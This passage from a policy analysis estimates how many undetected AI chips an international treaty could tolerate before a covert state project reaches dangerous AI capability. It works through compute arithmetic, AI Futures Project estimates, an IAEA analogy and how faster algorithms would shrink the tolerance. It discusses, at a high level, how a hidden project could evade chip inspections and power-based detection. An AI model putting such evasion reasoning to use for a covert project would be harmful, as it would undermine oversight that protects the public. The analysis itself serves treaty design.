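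The 16-chip limit leaves a wide technical margin. Sixteen chips can do about 39 chip-years of work in 2.4 years, so finishing the final run on them in that time would take an efficiency gain of about 8,000-fold. If efficiency tripled every year, that margin would be gone in about eight years. The draft's real gap is the number of chips that inspectors fail to find, which a member of the institute's team guesses would be between 10,000 and 500,000. The tolerance in the example is near the bottom of that range.

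The AI Futures Project thinks a deal could probably survive a much larger gap. *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median at 1.5 million chips before any detection, about 70 times the tolerance in the example. The two figures differ mainly because they assume different amounts of computing are needed to reach a dangerous capability. In the group's scenario, a covert project with 500,000 chips needs about 14 years, or about 7 million chip-years, to outperform top human experts. With that requirement and the same 2.4 years, the rule gives a tolerance of about 2.9 million chips.

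So the rule supports either conclusion, depending on which capability the treaty has to prevent and how much computing power the research needs. If a model one or two generations ahead of today's would be dangerous enough, a few tens of thousands of missing chips are too many. If only AI better than every human expert is dangerous, and the research is as slow as the AI Futures Project expects, a treaty could survive more than a million missing chips. The IAEA's cautious definition of a significant quantity supports using the lower figure. A treaty that followed the same standard would assume that the research needs little computing power until someone showed otherwise.

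### Why the tolerance might shrink, and why it might not

A fixed tolerance would become less safe as AI improved. If the covert project gets better algorithms from outside that cut the compute needed for training to a third each year, while the compute needed for research stays the same, the tolerable gap in the example falls from 21,000 chips to about 12,600 after one year and 9,700 after two. If better agents also cut the compute needed for research to a third each year, the gap falls to about 7,000 chips after one year, 2,400 after two, and 16 after about six and a half. Better agents would also reduce the staff the project needs, so whistleblowers would take longer to expose it.

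Astral Codex Ten argues that once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's computers, agreements that depend on counting chips will stop working, because any country could hide the few chips needed. The essay therefore treats a treaty as a way to gain a decade or two. A treaty that also slows algorithmic progress would extend that time, which is the best argument for restricting large-scale research even when a ban cannot directly stop a covert project.

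The counter-argument is that experiments limit a covert project more than agents do, because the agents may have to test ideas in runs nearly as large as the final one. In the example, one test at a tenth of full size would use more compute than was set aside for all the research, and nine would use up all the compute that a tenfold gain saves. In that case secret research would take at least as much compute as direct training, and the treaty could use the looser figure of 130,000 chips.

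That is also the most the argument can justify in this example, because a state could always train directly. The looser figure would work only if inspectors were sure of finding a site that draws about 130 megawatts, the power 130,000 linked chips would use. The evidence on whether small tests are enough is too weak to settle the choice. Too strict a tolerance means more inspections and more false alarms, while too loose a tolerance could let the project finish. A treaty could start near the strict figure and relax it if controlled trials showed that agents achieve little without large experiments.
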